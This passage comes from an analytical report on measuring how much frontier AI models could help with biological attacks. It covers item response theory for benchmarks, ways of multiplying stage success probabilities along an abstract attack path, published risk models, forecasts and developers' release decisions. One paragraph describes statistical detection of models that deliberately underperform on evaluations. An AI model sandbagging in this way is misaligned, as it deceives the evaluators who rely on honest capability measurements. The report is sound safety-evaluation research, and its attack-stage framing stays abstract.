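The laboratory trial was becoming out of date while it was still running. Participants got access to GPT-5 about two weeks before the end, and to Claude Opus 4.1 four days before. The results appeared in February 2026, six months after the last session, and Anthropic reported on Mythos Preview two months later. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst-case risk from the most capable models.

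The success rate of people with only the internet should change slowly, because it doesn't depend on which model is newest. But the finding about DNA assembly may already be out of date. Models gave poor advice on it in 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 has since earned full marks on a related design task in ABC-Bench, on the attempts it didn't refuse. Novices with a current model might get considerably further if wrong sequences were the main obstacle, but they might not if the obstacle was handling the materials.

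Developers can't run an eight-week trial for every release. Vaccaro and colleagues propose using past trials to predict uplift from a new model's test scores, and running a new trial only as a spot check or when the prediction is worrying. This method would need many more comparable trials than now exist. It would also work badly once the tests saturate, because two models with the same near-perfect score would get the same prediction even if one was much more helpful in practice.

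Anthropic's list of tests for Mythos 5.1 no longer includes the scenario trial. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* warns that slow studies graded by experts may become impractical as models improve faster. A quicker option than the full sequence would be to repeat only the laboratory task on which models gave the worst advice in 2025, with a current model and a new internet-only group. This would test the finding most likely to have changed.

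## Placing different models on one scale

Vaccaro and colleagues proposed predicting uplift from test scores. This works only if a given score means the same thing for every model, and published scores often don't meet that condition. For example, a score of 45% on the Virology Capabilities Test is slightly above the experts' average on the older version but about twice their average on the current, stricter version.

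The number of attempts can matter even more. A model with a 30% chance of answering each question correctly scores 30% with one attempt per question, but 76% with four if any success counts. Graders and tools also vary, and readers usually can't correct for the differences. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared several developers' reports and found that all were weak on detailed test conditions.

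Refusals distort comparisons too. Wintermute and colleagues (2026) gave 61 legitimate biological analyses to 16 combinations of model and software. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74%, and the most common cause was the provider's filter stopping the request before the model began to reason about it. Counting those refusals as wrong answers would make a model's rank depend partly on its provider's filter.

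Running every model through the same procedure removes most of these problems. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) did this with 27 models and eight biology tests, running each test ten times. But some models can't be run on every test, because developers withdraw old models before new tests exist and outsiders can't run OpenAI's private questions on other companies' models. If testers average whatever scores each model has, a model with scores from only the hard tests will look weak.

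### Ability and difficulty

Item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing, deals with this problem by estimating the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together. American graduate admissions exams such as the GRE use it. In a common version, the chance that a model answers an item (a single question or task) correctly is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(t − b)))

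where t is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a, called discrimination, is how sharply the item separates stronger models from weaker ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. If a is 1.5, a model one unit above the difficulty has an 82% chance, and a model one unit below has an 18% chance.

Because P follows a curve, equal gains in ability don't produce equal gains in score. On a test whose items all have the same difficulty and discrimination, rising from 10% to 40% takes the same gain in ability as rising from 40% to 80%, although the first quadruples the score and the second only doubles it. Justen found that the best score on the text-only part of the virology test more than quadrupled between late 2022 and April 2025. That was a large improvement, but the multiple alone doesn't show how much ability increased.

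Items also differ in how precisely they measure a model's ability. An item is more useful if the chance of success, P, changes quickly with ability, and less useful if the answer is mostly luck. The rate of change is aP(1 − P), and the variance of a single right-or-wrong answer is P(1 − P). Dividing the square of the rate by the variance gives the item's information, a²P(1 − P). The table shows how information falls as P moves away from 0.5, with a set to 1.5.

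| Model's ability above the item's difficulty | Chance of a correct answer | Information | Items needed to match one at the model's level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 units | 50% | 0.56 | 1 |
| 1 unit | 82% | 0.34 | 1.7 |
| 2 units | 95% | 0.10 | 5.5 |
| 3 units | 99% | 0.024 | 23 |

The standard error of an ability estimate is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total information. Ten items at the model's own level give a standard error of about 0.4 units, while ten items three units below it give about 2. A saturated item therefore provides almost no information about the model's ability, and an item three units too hard is just as uninformative because nearly every model fails it.

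If a model answers everything correctly, the estimate of its ability has no upper limit, because a higher ability always makes a perfect score more likely. Testers can say only that the model is probably above some level. Harder items would solve this, but SecureBio's *When AI outgrows our best scientists* argues that tests written by experts have little room left to get harder.

### RAND's study of biology benchmarks

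In the RAND study *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, published in August 2026, Ellison, Lee and colleagues used item response theory to ask what AI can do now that it could not do before. They found that many benchmark tasks no longer provide useful information, but a frontier of tasks still separates models. Recent gains came mostly in difficult tasks that, in theory, bear on real-world risks.

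If that is right, average scores understate recent progress. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, and old and new models can both do 70 of them. On the other 30, the success rate is 20% for the old models and 60% for the new ones. The overall score rises from 76% to 88%. That 12-point gain looks like a slowdown near the maximum score, although the models gained 40 points on the tasks where they had room to improve.

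However, some concentration of gains in hard tasks is inevitable. If a model's ability rises from 2 to 3, its chance of success on an item with difficulty 0 and discrimination 1.5 rises by less than 4 percentage points, from 95% to 99%. On an item with the same discrimination but difficulty 2.5, it rises by 36 points, from 32% to 68%. The gain is about ten times larger on the hard item, though both gains come from the same rise in ability. The pattern RAND found is therefore not a sign that models are improving especially fast at dangerous work. It is more worrying that the hard tasks may be the ones relevant to harm, but that relevance is theoretical.

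Developers could save time by dropping the uninformative tasks. But they should probably keep a few, because a strong model that suddenly fails easy questions has either lost an ability or stopped using it.

### Comparing models that took different tests

Item response theory can also compare two models that have no test in common, if other models link them. In this example, every item in a test has the same difficulty, and a is 1.

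| Model | Test 1 | Test 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 73% | Not taken |
| B | 50% | 27% |
| C | Not taken | 50% |

If B's ability is set at 0, its score of 50% on Test 1 means that test's difficulty is also 0. A's 73% on the same test implies an ability of 1. B scored 27% on Test 2, which puts that test's difficulty at 1, so C's 50% on it implies an ability of 1. A and C are equally able, although their raw scores are 23 points apart.

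The comparison depends entirely on B. Suppose B could have scored 50% on Test 2 but refused 46% of the questions, and the testers counted the refusals as errors. Then the two tests are equally hard and C's true ability is 0, but B's refusals make C look one unit stronger, even though C refused nothing. In a table of ordinary scores, B's refusals would have changed only B's score.

The choice of B as the zero point was arbitrary. Adding the same number to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, so anyone who publishes such a scale has to choose a reference point. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), Epoch AI fixes its Epoch Capabilities Index by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A difference of 20 points on that index equals the gap between those two models on Epoch's tests, and does not directly measure help or harm.

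### SecureBio's Bio Capabilities Index

SecureBio's Bio Capabilities Index gives each model a single score. It is published on a dashboard that covers more than three years, nine companies and over a dozen measures. The index uses the same method as Epoch's index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes this method, which puts separate benchmarks on one scale. SecureBio runs its tests with identical configurations, so differences in tools and number of attempts should affect the index much less than they affect scores taken from developers' reports.

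Epoch's method works on whole benchmarks, as *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) points out. The method in effect treats each test as a single item, with the overall score in place of a right or wrong answer. An index built this way can show that a test no longer separates models, but not which of its questions still separate them.

Leading models on the dashboard are still improving, and an index can track that improvement for longer than any single test because harder tests can be added as old ones saturate. On Epoch's general scale, estimated ability has risen in a straight line over time. The calculation doesn't use dates, so the rise is a real finding, but its straightness is less certain because the assumed curve determines what counts as an equal step in ability.

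It is unclear how much of the index is specific to biology. In *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a talk about SecureBio's work, Cai (2025) said that trends in biology seemed to match those in other fields. Ai2, a nonprofit AI research institute, analyzed the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy and found that its scores were more closely tied to general reasoning than to safety. A biology index may therefore rise mostly because models are improving in general. The rise would be no less dangerous, but the index would be a poor way to spot a model with unusual biological skill. It would be more useful to compare a model's biology score with the score its general ability predicts.

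Human experts are also hard to place on the scale. They often answer only part of a test, which item response theory can handle in theory, but an estimate based on two questions has a standard error of at least 0.9 units when a is 1.5. Another problem is that the question difficulties are estimated from models' answers. A question that is easy for a model because the answer is in an obscure paper may be very hard for a virologist, while a question about a blurry photograph may be hard for a model and easy for a virologist.

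### When the assumptions fail

Placing models on a single scale assumes that one ability explains their results. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* by giving 192 language models eight safety benchmarks with more than 5,000 questions. They found three abilities, which they named refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Scores on some tests even moved in opposite directions, because one test rewards refusing harmful requests and another rewards answering harmless ones. Averaging the two scores can hide both tendencies.

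Those were mostly tests of behavior, and tests of biological knowledge probably agree with each other more. But a single score can still hide large differences between models. The same study found 41 pairs of models that a 40-question test could not tell apart by ability, yet the two models in a typical pair disagreed on 1,052 questions, about a fifth of the total.

Testers can estimate several abilities for each model instead of one, but *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) warns that the results depend on which models and tests they include. If every model in the sample is good at both virology and programming, the data can't show that these are separate skills, but a later model that is good at only one of them might.

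The formula also assumes that, once we know a model's ability, knowing its answer to one question doesn't help us predict its answer to another. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) notes that this assumption is doubtful for some AI benchmarks. It is also doubtful for TroubleshootingBench, because the benchmark has three questions about each protocol. Treating each protocol as one item worth up to three marks would be safer.

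A shortage of models is a bigger problem in biology. With ten models, testers must estimate each item's difficulty and discrimination from ten results. Repeating the test makes each model's success rate more precise but doesn't add more models. If all ten get an item right every time, testers learn only that it is easy for those models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had 192 models and still caution that new models will need their own calibration.

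The models aren't independent either. Successive versions of Claude or GPT share much of their training, so they are likely to share blind spots. Suppose a sample has 20 models in five families of four, and answers to an item have a correlation of 0.5 within each family after allowing for ability. Those 20 models then provide about as much information on the item's difficulty as eight unrelated ones, and the usual margins of error will be too narrow.

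Resampling the questions doesn't fix this. *FrontierCS 2* (2026), which adapts Epoch's method to coding agents, calculates its intervals by resampling tasks, so they account for the choice of tasks but not the choice of agents. A simple check is to leave out one developer's models at a time, refit the scale and see whether the ranking of the remaining models changes.

Refusals can also damage the scale by making a question appear easier for weaker models. If the strongest models refuse a question that weaker ones answer correctly, scoring refusals as errors can make the question's estimated discrimination negative. Ai2 found a similar pattern in the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, where models with stronger general reasoning got lower scores because the scoring Ai2 studied treated a refusal or a failure as the desired result.

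Leaving refused questions blank biases the scale less than marking them wrong, but calibrating the scale on helpful-only models would avoid most of the bias. When that isn't possible, testers could treat willingness to answer as a second ability.

Unusual answer patterns can also help identify faulty questions. Stanford AIMS Lab reports that up to 84% of the questions flagged this way had faults, such as a wrong answer key. This method would be useful for biology tests because few people can check the keys by hand, though it could also flag a question only because strong models refuse to answer it.

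Similar statistics can reveal a model that fails on purpose. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues caught 90% of the runs in which they had told a model to underperform on certain categories of question, but they also wrongly flagged 10% of honest runs. If one run in 20 were dishonest, about two-thirds of the flagged runs would be false alarms, so a flag is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove dishonesty. The method worked less well when a model underperformed on everything, because the model then looked like an ordinary weaker one. Comparing the model's results with its own earlier ones caught 84% of those cases. Models trained to hide their abilities would probably be harder to catch than models only prompted to do so.

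### One scale or five

A single scale can hide a serious weakness at one stage. Suppose a test has 12 questions on each of the five stages, all with the same difficulty and discrimination. One model gets about 73% on every stage. Another gets 88% on four stages and 13% on release, which also averages 73%. Because the questions discriminate equally, the estimate of ability depends only on the total score, so both models get the same place on the scale.

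An index can also leave out a stage. None of the newer automatic tests covers release, so a model could get much better at planning a release without changing its score on an index built from those tests.

Separate scales would show these differences but would need many more questions. Suppose a stage's questions have a discrimination of 1.5 and difficulties spread evenly from three units below the model's ability to three units above it. Each question gives about 0.24 units of information on average. Twelve questions give a standard error of about 0.6, too large to distinguish most current models. Reducing the error to 0.3 would take about 45 questions per stage, or 225 in all, even if testers knew every difficulty exactly. *Enough is enough* notes that questions in fields such as biology are expensive to write.

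The scales would also need a common reference point. Scores of 1 on acquisition and 1 on formulation don't mean equal skill, because each scale has its own arbitrary zero. Testers could set zero at the median score of specialists in each stage. A model's score would then show how it compares with a typical specialist, although specialists in production may be much better at their work than specialists in release are at theirs.

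Calibration would also require models from several developers, preferably in helpful-only versions. OpenAI can't get these from its competitors, and has good reasons not to share its questions with them. An outside organization trusted by all the developers could hold the questions and run the models, much as SecureBio already does with its own tests.

A less demanding approach is to fit all five abilities together, using results at each stage to help estimate the others. This works well for typical models but poorly for those with uneven abilities across stages, which matter most here. Suppose abilities at different stages have a correlation of 0.9, and a model is two standard deviations above average on four of them. Its answers to the 12 release questions suggest that it is only average at release. Because 12 questions are weak evidence, the combined estimate for release is about 1.15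 standard deviations above average, which removes more than half of the apparent weakness. Testers who use this method should therefore also publish the estimate from the release questions alone, with its wide margin of error.

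## Combining stage results into a judgement on the whole path

An attacker has to get through every stage, so separate stage scores don't show how likely a whole attempt is to succeed. Evaluators can combine the scores in several ways, and the method they choose can change which of two models ranks higher.

### Five ways to join the scores

This example has two invented models and five abstract steps. Each number is the chance that a person using the model completes the step. The last column is for someone who has both models and uses the better one for each step.

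| Step | Model A | Model B | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| **Average** | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.87 |
| **Minimum** | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| **Product** | 0.18 | 0.056 | 0.48 |
| **Steps at 0.60 or above** | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| **Steps at 0.75 or above** | 2 | 3 | 4 |

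An average lets a high score on one step make up for a low score on another. That is reasonable for tracking how much a model's general knowledge of biology has improved, but misleading for a path on which every step is necessary, because skill at planning can't make up for failure at another step. The two models have the same average, yet a person using model A is more than three times as likely to finish.

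The minimum is a useful upper bound on the chance of completing the whole path, because nobody can pass all five steps more often than the hardest one. But it doesn't reflect how moderate risks of failure add up. The minimum is 0.60 whether one step has a 0.60 chance of success and the other four are certain, or all five have a 0.60 chance. The chance of completing the whole path is 0.60 in the first case but about 0.08 in the second, if the steps are independent.

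Multiplying the numbers for the stages gives the chance of completing the path, provided that each number is the chance of passing a necessary step given success at all the earlier ones. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) point out in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that the product is then exact and requires no assumption of independence. Stage tests don't measure these conditional chances because they test each stage by itself, so anyone who multiplies their results is assuming that success at one stage is unrelated to success at the next.

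Counting the stages that score above a threshold ignores how far above it each score is. Model A ranks higher with a threshold of 0.60 and model B with a threshold of 0.75, so the ranking depends on which threshold is chosen. OpenAI used this kind of rule when it reported that models scored above 20% on every stage. If those scores were independent probabilities of success, the chance of completing every stage could be anywhere from 0.03% to 100%.

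The full profile, meaning all five scores side by side, loses no information and makes model B's weakness at step 5 obvious. But two people can reach opposite conclusions from the same profile, and a developer could wait for the results before deciding which weak step is reassuring. It is probably best to publish the profile, use the product of the scores to explore it, and write down the rule for interpreting both beforehand.

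### One person with several models

Suppose each developer had decided that a 0.25 chance of completing the whole path would be too high. The chance is 0.18 with model A and 0.056 with model B, so both models pass. A person with access to both has a 0.48 chance, which neither developer's assessment would have shown because each tested only its own model.

The chance of success could be higher even than 0.48, because model B may succeed at step 4 when model A fails. If the models fail independently and the user can recognize a good answer, the chance of passing step 4 with both models is 1 − 0.30 × 0.35, or about 0.90. The same calculation for all five steps gives about 0.70 for the whole path.

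Real users may also do much worse than 0.48, because they have to know which model to trust at each step. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, the people with models used several, with OpenAI's models accounting for about 42% of the text processed, Google's for 33% and Anthropic's for 26%. They were still no more likely to finish than people with only the internet. In Zhang and colleagues' trial, novices with several models often scored below the best model working alone.

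Specialized tools raise the same problem. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that a general model combined with AI tools for biological design may have abilities that developers miss when they evaluate each one alone. A general model can help someone choose a tool, prepare its inputs and interpret its outputs. The brief therefore recommends testing the combinations. This is sensible but quickly becomes expensive, since ten models and ten tools make 100 pairs. Testers could start with the pairs in which one member is strong at the step where the other is weak.

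### When the steps are not independent

The chances of passing each of the five steps limit the chance of passing all of them, but don't determine it. People who use the better model at each step have failure chances of 0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.30 and 0.20, which add up to 0.65. If nobody failed more than one step, 65% of people would fail one and 35% would pass all five. If the failures overlapped as much as possible, everyone who passed the hardest step would also pass the others, so 70% would pass all five.

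In general, the chance of passing all five steps is at most the smallest of the five individual chances, and at least their sum minus 4, or zero if that is negative.

| | Lowest possible | If independent | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 0.18 | 0.60 |
| Model B | 0 | 0.056 | 0.10 |
| Better of the two | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.70 |

However the steps are related, users of model B can't exceed 0.10, and a person who uses the better model at each step can't fall below 0.35. These limits are less informative for model A, where the range from 0 to 0.60 is too wide to support any conclusion.

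Differences in skill between attackers usually make the true chance of completing every step higher than the product of the average chances at each step. If half of all attackers have a 0.90 chance at each of five steps and the other half have 0.30, the average chance at each step is 0.60, and the product is 0.08, or 8%. But the skilled half finish 59% of the time and the unskilled half almost never, so about 30% of all attackers finish, nearly four times the product.

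Anterola and colleagues deal with this by estimating the chances separately for each type of attacker, from novices with a basic science education to state programs. Separate estimates are also more useful, since a figure of 30% describes neither half of the attackers in the example. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) allows for a shared cause, such as skill, that influences several steps.

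Dependence can also make the product too high, because a choice that makes an early step easier may make a later one harder. The 2024 trial couldn't detect this because its tasks were unconnected. The scores for Gupta and colleagues' continuous plans are closer to the conditional probabilities that should be multiplied, but they include the later parts of plans that would have failed early.

Trials with people already contain some of the missing information. OpenAI compared how many participants reached 8 out of 10 on each task. Counting the participants who reached 8 on all five tasks would show how strongly success at one task is associated with success at the others, without new participants.

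### Why saturated steps drop out

If two models both score 0.95 on a step, that step multiplies both products by 0.95 and doesn't change the ratio between them. Improving on that step could raise either product by only about 5%, because a chance of 0.95 can't rise above 1.

| Change to model B | Chance of finishing |
|---|---|
| None | 0.056 |
| Steps 1, 2 and 3 all become certain | 0.065 |
| Step 4 becomes certain | 0.086 |
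| Step 5 becomes certain | 0.56 |

Harder questions about steps 1 to 3 would therefore add very little information about the whole path. If each score comes from 12 independent questions, the standard error of model B's product is about 0.05, almost as large as the product itself, and step 5 accounts for about nine-tenths of the variance. Testers who can add more questions should use nearly all of them on step 5.

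An exception arises when better work at an early stage raises the chance of success later. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), the companion to Murray and colleagues' paper, gives the example of some cyberattacks in which the preparatory steps can hardly fail but the quality of what they produce varies a lot. Two models with the same near-perfect score on an early stage could differ in the quality of their work, and a test that starts every stage afresh would miss the difference. Testers could check for it by starting a later stage from the model's own earlier work.

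Unlike in the example, a saturated written test of a real stage leaves the chance of completing the physical step uncertain. That chance is even more uncertain for a step with no test, where it could be anything from 0 to 1. So among the five real stages, another test of laboratory troubleshooting would probably add less than a first good test of formulation or release.

### Adding what people can do unaided

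None of these products measures uplift, because they leave out what the person could have done without a model. The next table adds an invented baseline for someone with no AI help.

| Step | Unaided | With A | With B | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
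| **All five** | 0.0096 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.48 |
| **Compared with unaided** | 1 | 19 times | 12 times | 50 times |

The chance of success at step 5 with model B rises from 0.10 to 0.20 if the person can ignore the model where they do better without it. This doubles the chance of finishing the whole path with model B. The calculation assumes that the person recognizes bad advice. Someone who trusted the model throughout would still have a 0.056 chance of finishing.

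The baseline also changes which results look important. Model A helps most at step 5, where it multiplies the unaided chance of success by 4. At step 1 it multiplies that chance by only about 1.1, but its score there is its highest, 0.90, so a table of raw scores would draw attention to the wrong step.

Several modest gains can matter as much as one large one. If a model raises the chance of success at each of five steps by a fifth, the chance of completing all five becomes about two and a half times as high. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) makes a similar argument about ESM3, an AI model used in protein design. It cites a mathematical result from Sandberg and Nelson (2020) that making several steps easier has much the same effect as shortening the path, if biological attacks and attackers follow a power law, in which a few are far more extreme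 than the rest. The paper's judgement that ESM3 could ease four of seven steps is subjective, and the paper gives no measured success rates.

Ratios can mislead when the unaided chance of success is tiny. A fiftyfold increase from one in a million still gives a chance of only one in 20,000. Whether that is acceptable depends on how many people try and how much harm each success would do. Evaluators should therefore report the unaided chance along with the ratio.

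In biology, the chance of success without AI help is very hard to estimate. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2026) reported that uncertain data, differences between settings and the role of tacit knowledge make credible baselines harder to set. One of the few measured figures comes from Hong and colleagues' internet-only group, but it covers only harmless tasks in a laboratory that others had equipped.

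### Why real scores are not probabilities

The example treats scores as chances of success, which published stage scores are not. A rubric score of 60% could mean that six answers in ten would work and the rest are worthless, or that every answer contains 60% of the required points and none would work. Gated marking brings the score closer to whether an answer would work as written, but the score still isn't a probability. OpenAI's tasks also concern different agents, so the product of their scores would describe a path that nobody could follow.

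People can also repair mistakes. If someone can try step 5 ten times with model B, with a 0.10 chance of success each time, the chance of at least one success is 0.65. The chance of finishing the whole path then rises from 0.056 to about 0.36. This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, that the person has enough time and materials, and that they can notice when an attempt fails. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, completion was rare even though participants were allowed unlimited attempts.

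Help from other sources has a similar effect. If a colleague had a 0.80 chance of completing step 5, model B's user would have about a 0.45 chance of completing the whole path, even without a second model. Model B's weak score is therefore reassuring only about people who have no such colleague.

Multiplying the test scores for each stage gives an estimate of the chance of completing the whole path. Ignoring people's ability to fix mistakes and get outside help makes this estimate too low, while ignoring the difficulty of physical work makes it too high. Nobody knows how far these errors cancel out.

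### Published models that chain the steps

Murray and colleagues at the research organization SaferAI multiply three quantities: how often people attempt an attack, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much harm a successful attack does. They estimate each quantity first without AI and then with it. They developed the method on cyberattacks but intend it for biological weapons too.

They distinguish three ways of combining steps to calculate the chance of success. Where every step is necessary, they multiply the steps' probabilities. Where an attacker can try several routes and needs only one to work, they calculate the chance that at least one succeeds. With three independent routes at 0.20 each, that chance is about 0.49. Where choosing one route rules out the others, the attacker has only the chosen route's 0.20 chance. Confusing the last two cases can therefore change the estimate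 for a single step by more than a factor of two.

Experts supply the numbers by estimating, for each step, how likely an attacker would be to succeed with a model that can do benchmark tasks up to a certain difficulty. They give a best guess and a range, discuss their answers and revise them. A Monte Carlo simulation then draws thousands of values from the ranges and calculates the risk for each draw. Murray and colleagues use only benchmarks that are not saturated. One risk model can take experts up to a month of part-time work.

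Anterola and colleagues applied the method to biology in July 2026, starting from OpenAI's five stages. They multiply the probabilities of success at each stage, but treat acquisition and delivery (their name for release) as stages with several possible routes. Giving each of these two stages a low probability based on only one route would underestimate the chance of success.

They concluded that nobody can yet calculate a defensible threshold this way, because doing so requires a biological test that is unsaturated, widely accepted and covers the whole path, and they found none. They suggested that a threshold might apply if simulations showed that a model multiplied the chance of success by more than an agreed factor, for example two, at the 90th percentile, and the gain was concentrated at acquisition, formulation and delivery. Gains on the saturated early stages could not trigger it by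 themselves.

That restriction makes sense while the later stages are the bottleneck. Anterola and colleagues think the physical barriers still hold but are weakening as laboratories become more automated, so evaluators would have to keep checking them. They also found no test specific to delivery, so a threshold that depends on gains in delivery could fail to be triggered because nobody had measured them.

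Two choices in their model are questionable. They replaced magnification with enhancement, which means altering an agent to make it more dangerous. An attacker who uses a known threat may not need that step, in which case multiplying by its chance of success makes the result too low. They also count OpenAI's long-form questions as evidence about ideation, although the set covered all five stages. Some of the written knowledge needed for later stages may also have saturated, even if the physical work has not.

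Righetti estimated the annual chance that individuals or groups of up to five people would deliberately start an epidemic. Righetti's model multiplies six quantities, including the number of people with the necessary education and money, their chance of success in the laboratory and the share who would try. The estimate was 0.15% without further AI help. It rose to about 1% in a scenario where AI raised the share of science graduates who could do the laboratory work from 1% to 11% and also helped them produce satisfactory operational plans.

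In that scenario, the number of people able to make a virus grows elevenfold but the risk grows only sevenfold, mainly because most of the newly able people are in groups that Righetti considers less likely to try. The estimates are very uncertain. The 90% range without AI help runs from 0.02% to 1.4%, so its upper end is above the central estimate with AI. Eleven reviewers gave median estimates of 0.1% without AI help and 0.6% with it, a similar ratio, but they had read Righetti's reasoning first, which may have influenced them.

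Righetti also changed one quantity at a time. Expected deaths stayed below 10,000 a year when only science graduates' laboratory success rose to 10%, and below 33,000 when only the share of graduates who would try rose to one in a million. When both rose together, expected deaths exceeded 100,000 a year, so an evaluator who examined each change separately would have missed most of the danger.

### What forecasters expect

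Other researchers have asked people to estimate the overall risk directly. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 specialists and 22 general forecasters. The median specialist put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if models reached several hypothetical levels of ability, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the question was about 2028.

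Parry, Williams and colleagues asked how a result at one stage should change the estimate for the whole path in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. They told forecasters to imagine a repeat of the laboratory trial in which 25% of people with models finished, compared with 5% of those without. The median forecast for a major human-caused outbreak rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, so a fivefold gain in the laboratory little more than doubled the forecast risk.

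That is less than a simple product would give, but the two could be consistent, because the forecast also covered laboratory accidents and attacks by trained people, which help for novices would hardly affect. If novices accounted for a third of the risk and that part grew fivefold, the total would rise to about 2.3 times its original level, which is close to the forecasters' estimate.

The same forecasters had overestimated success in the real trial, the virologists most of all. The virologists' median forecast was that 30% of the internet-only group and 40% of the group with AI models would finish. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. Forecasters with a strong general record came closer, at 8% and 16%. This was one trial with small groups of forecasters, but it is a reason for caution about any risk model that relies on specialists' estimates of laboratory success.

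### The case for and against a single number

Murray and colleagues argue that numbers make a risk assessment easier to prove wrong. Later events could show that a predicted tenfold rise in damage was wrong, but they could not clearly contradict a company's claim that a model adds "significantly" to a risk. Numbers also allow firm limits, such as the American aviation requirement that failures which would prevent safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours.

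Experts can also sometimes catch incorrect probabilities. Murray and colleagues gave a cybersecurity specialist 12 probabilities to review, three of which they had deliberately falsified, and the specialist objected to all three. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one person in a field with many records of real attacks.

Biology has almost no such records, which is the best argument against a single number. Anterola and colleagues point out that nobody can check a biological risk model against attacks that have never happened. Better interviews can make experts' estimates more consistent with one another without making them more accurate. Righetti notes that experts have reached vastly different conclusions about nuclear terrorism even when using similar models.

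Multiplication also compounds errors. If experts overestimate each of five probabilities by 50%, the product is almost eight times too high. And a single figure can't show whether the risk comes from one weak barrier or five, which would call for different responses.

The ratio of the risk with AI to the risk without it is usually more trustworthy than an estimate of either risk alone. Many uncertain quantities, such as how many people want to cause an epidemic, affect both estimates in the same way and largely cancel out of the ratio. The cancellation fails if AI also changes how many people try. Developers would do better to publish a range for the ratio, along with the assumptions that affect it most, than a single figure for the annual risk.

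### A procedure for evaluators

Evaluators can reach a useful judgement even if they can't trust the number they get by multiplying the stage results together. They should write down their thresholds and rules before they see the results, and then work through six steps.

1. **Fix the model version.** Use the same checkpoint, tools and number of attempts for every stage. Otherwise the profile may combine the strengths and weaknesses of different systems.
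2. **Report refusals separately.** Take ability from a helpful-only version where possible, and give the released model's refusal rate for each stage beside it.
3. **Give each stage an interval.** The interval should cover the choice of questions as well as variation between attempts. A stage with no test gets the full range from 0 to 1.
4. **Mark saturated stages "not ruled out".** The label means that the test no longer supports a claim of safety. It doesn't mean that people can complete the stage.
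5. **Take the best available model for each stage.** Include other developers' models and any that people can download, as long as they answer the questions. Where an unaided person would do better than every model, use the unaided result.
6. **Judge the remaining bottleneck.** Find the stages where evidence still shows that people would often fail, compare them with what people can do unaided, and ask whether retries or outside help could remove the obstacle.

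In the invented example, steps 1 to 3 would be "not ruled out", so a cautious evaluator would assume that people can pass them. Using the better model at each step gives a pass rate of 0.70 at step 4 and 0.80 at step 5. The chance of passing both is therefore between 0.50 and 0.70, compared with at most 0.20 for an unaided person. These results show no bottleneck strong enough to support a claim of safety, even though each model looked much safer by itself. Supporting that claim would require evidence from outside the tests, such as a trial showing that people with both models still fail at the physical work.

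## From test results to a release decision

OpenAI and Anthropic have had to classify every new model on mixed evidence, some of it from tests that were no longer informative. The table lists their decisions on biological risk since early 2025.

| Date | Model | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Deep research | On the cusp of High |
| April 2025 | o3 | On the cusp of High |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Treated as High |
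| August 2025 | GPT-5 (thinking version) | Treated as High |
| June 2026 | Mythos 5 | CB-1, not CB-2 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | Treated as High |
| September 2026 | Mythos 5.1 | CB-1, not CB-2 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Treated as High, not Critical |
| November 2026 | Mythos 5.2 | Not CB-2 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | High |

### From "on the cusp" to High

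OpenAI's decision changed more than its evidence did between April and July 2025. OpenAI found that ChatGPT agent did no better than earlier models on 350 virology questions. The agent scored highest among the models on the written version of ProtocolQA, but below the median expert. Experts from Signature Science, a national security contractor, tried to get its help with novel weapons and rated none of their sessions as Critical.

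Eight people from SecureBio tested the agent by hand. They judged it roughly equal to o3, except on tasks that required finding and comparing many sources, where it did better. It correctly answered four of ten questions that needed a thorough literature search, while o3 had averaged 1.5. A model with o3's average chance on each question would get at least four right about one time in 20. SecureBio had also picked questions that o3 usually failed, which favors almost any other model. The agent scored below o3 on two other sets of questions, but the product seemed to change during testing and began to answer after only a few seconds of reasoning.

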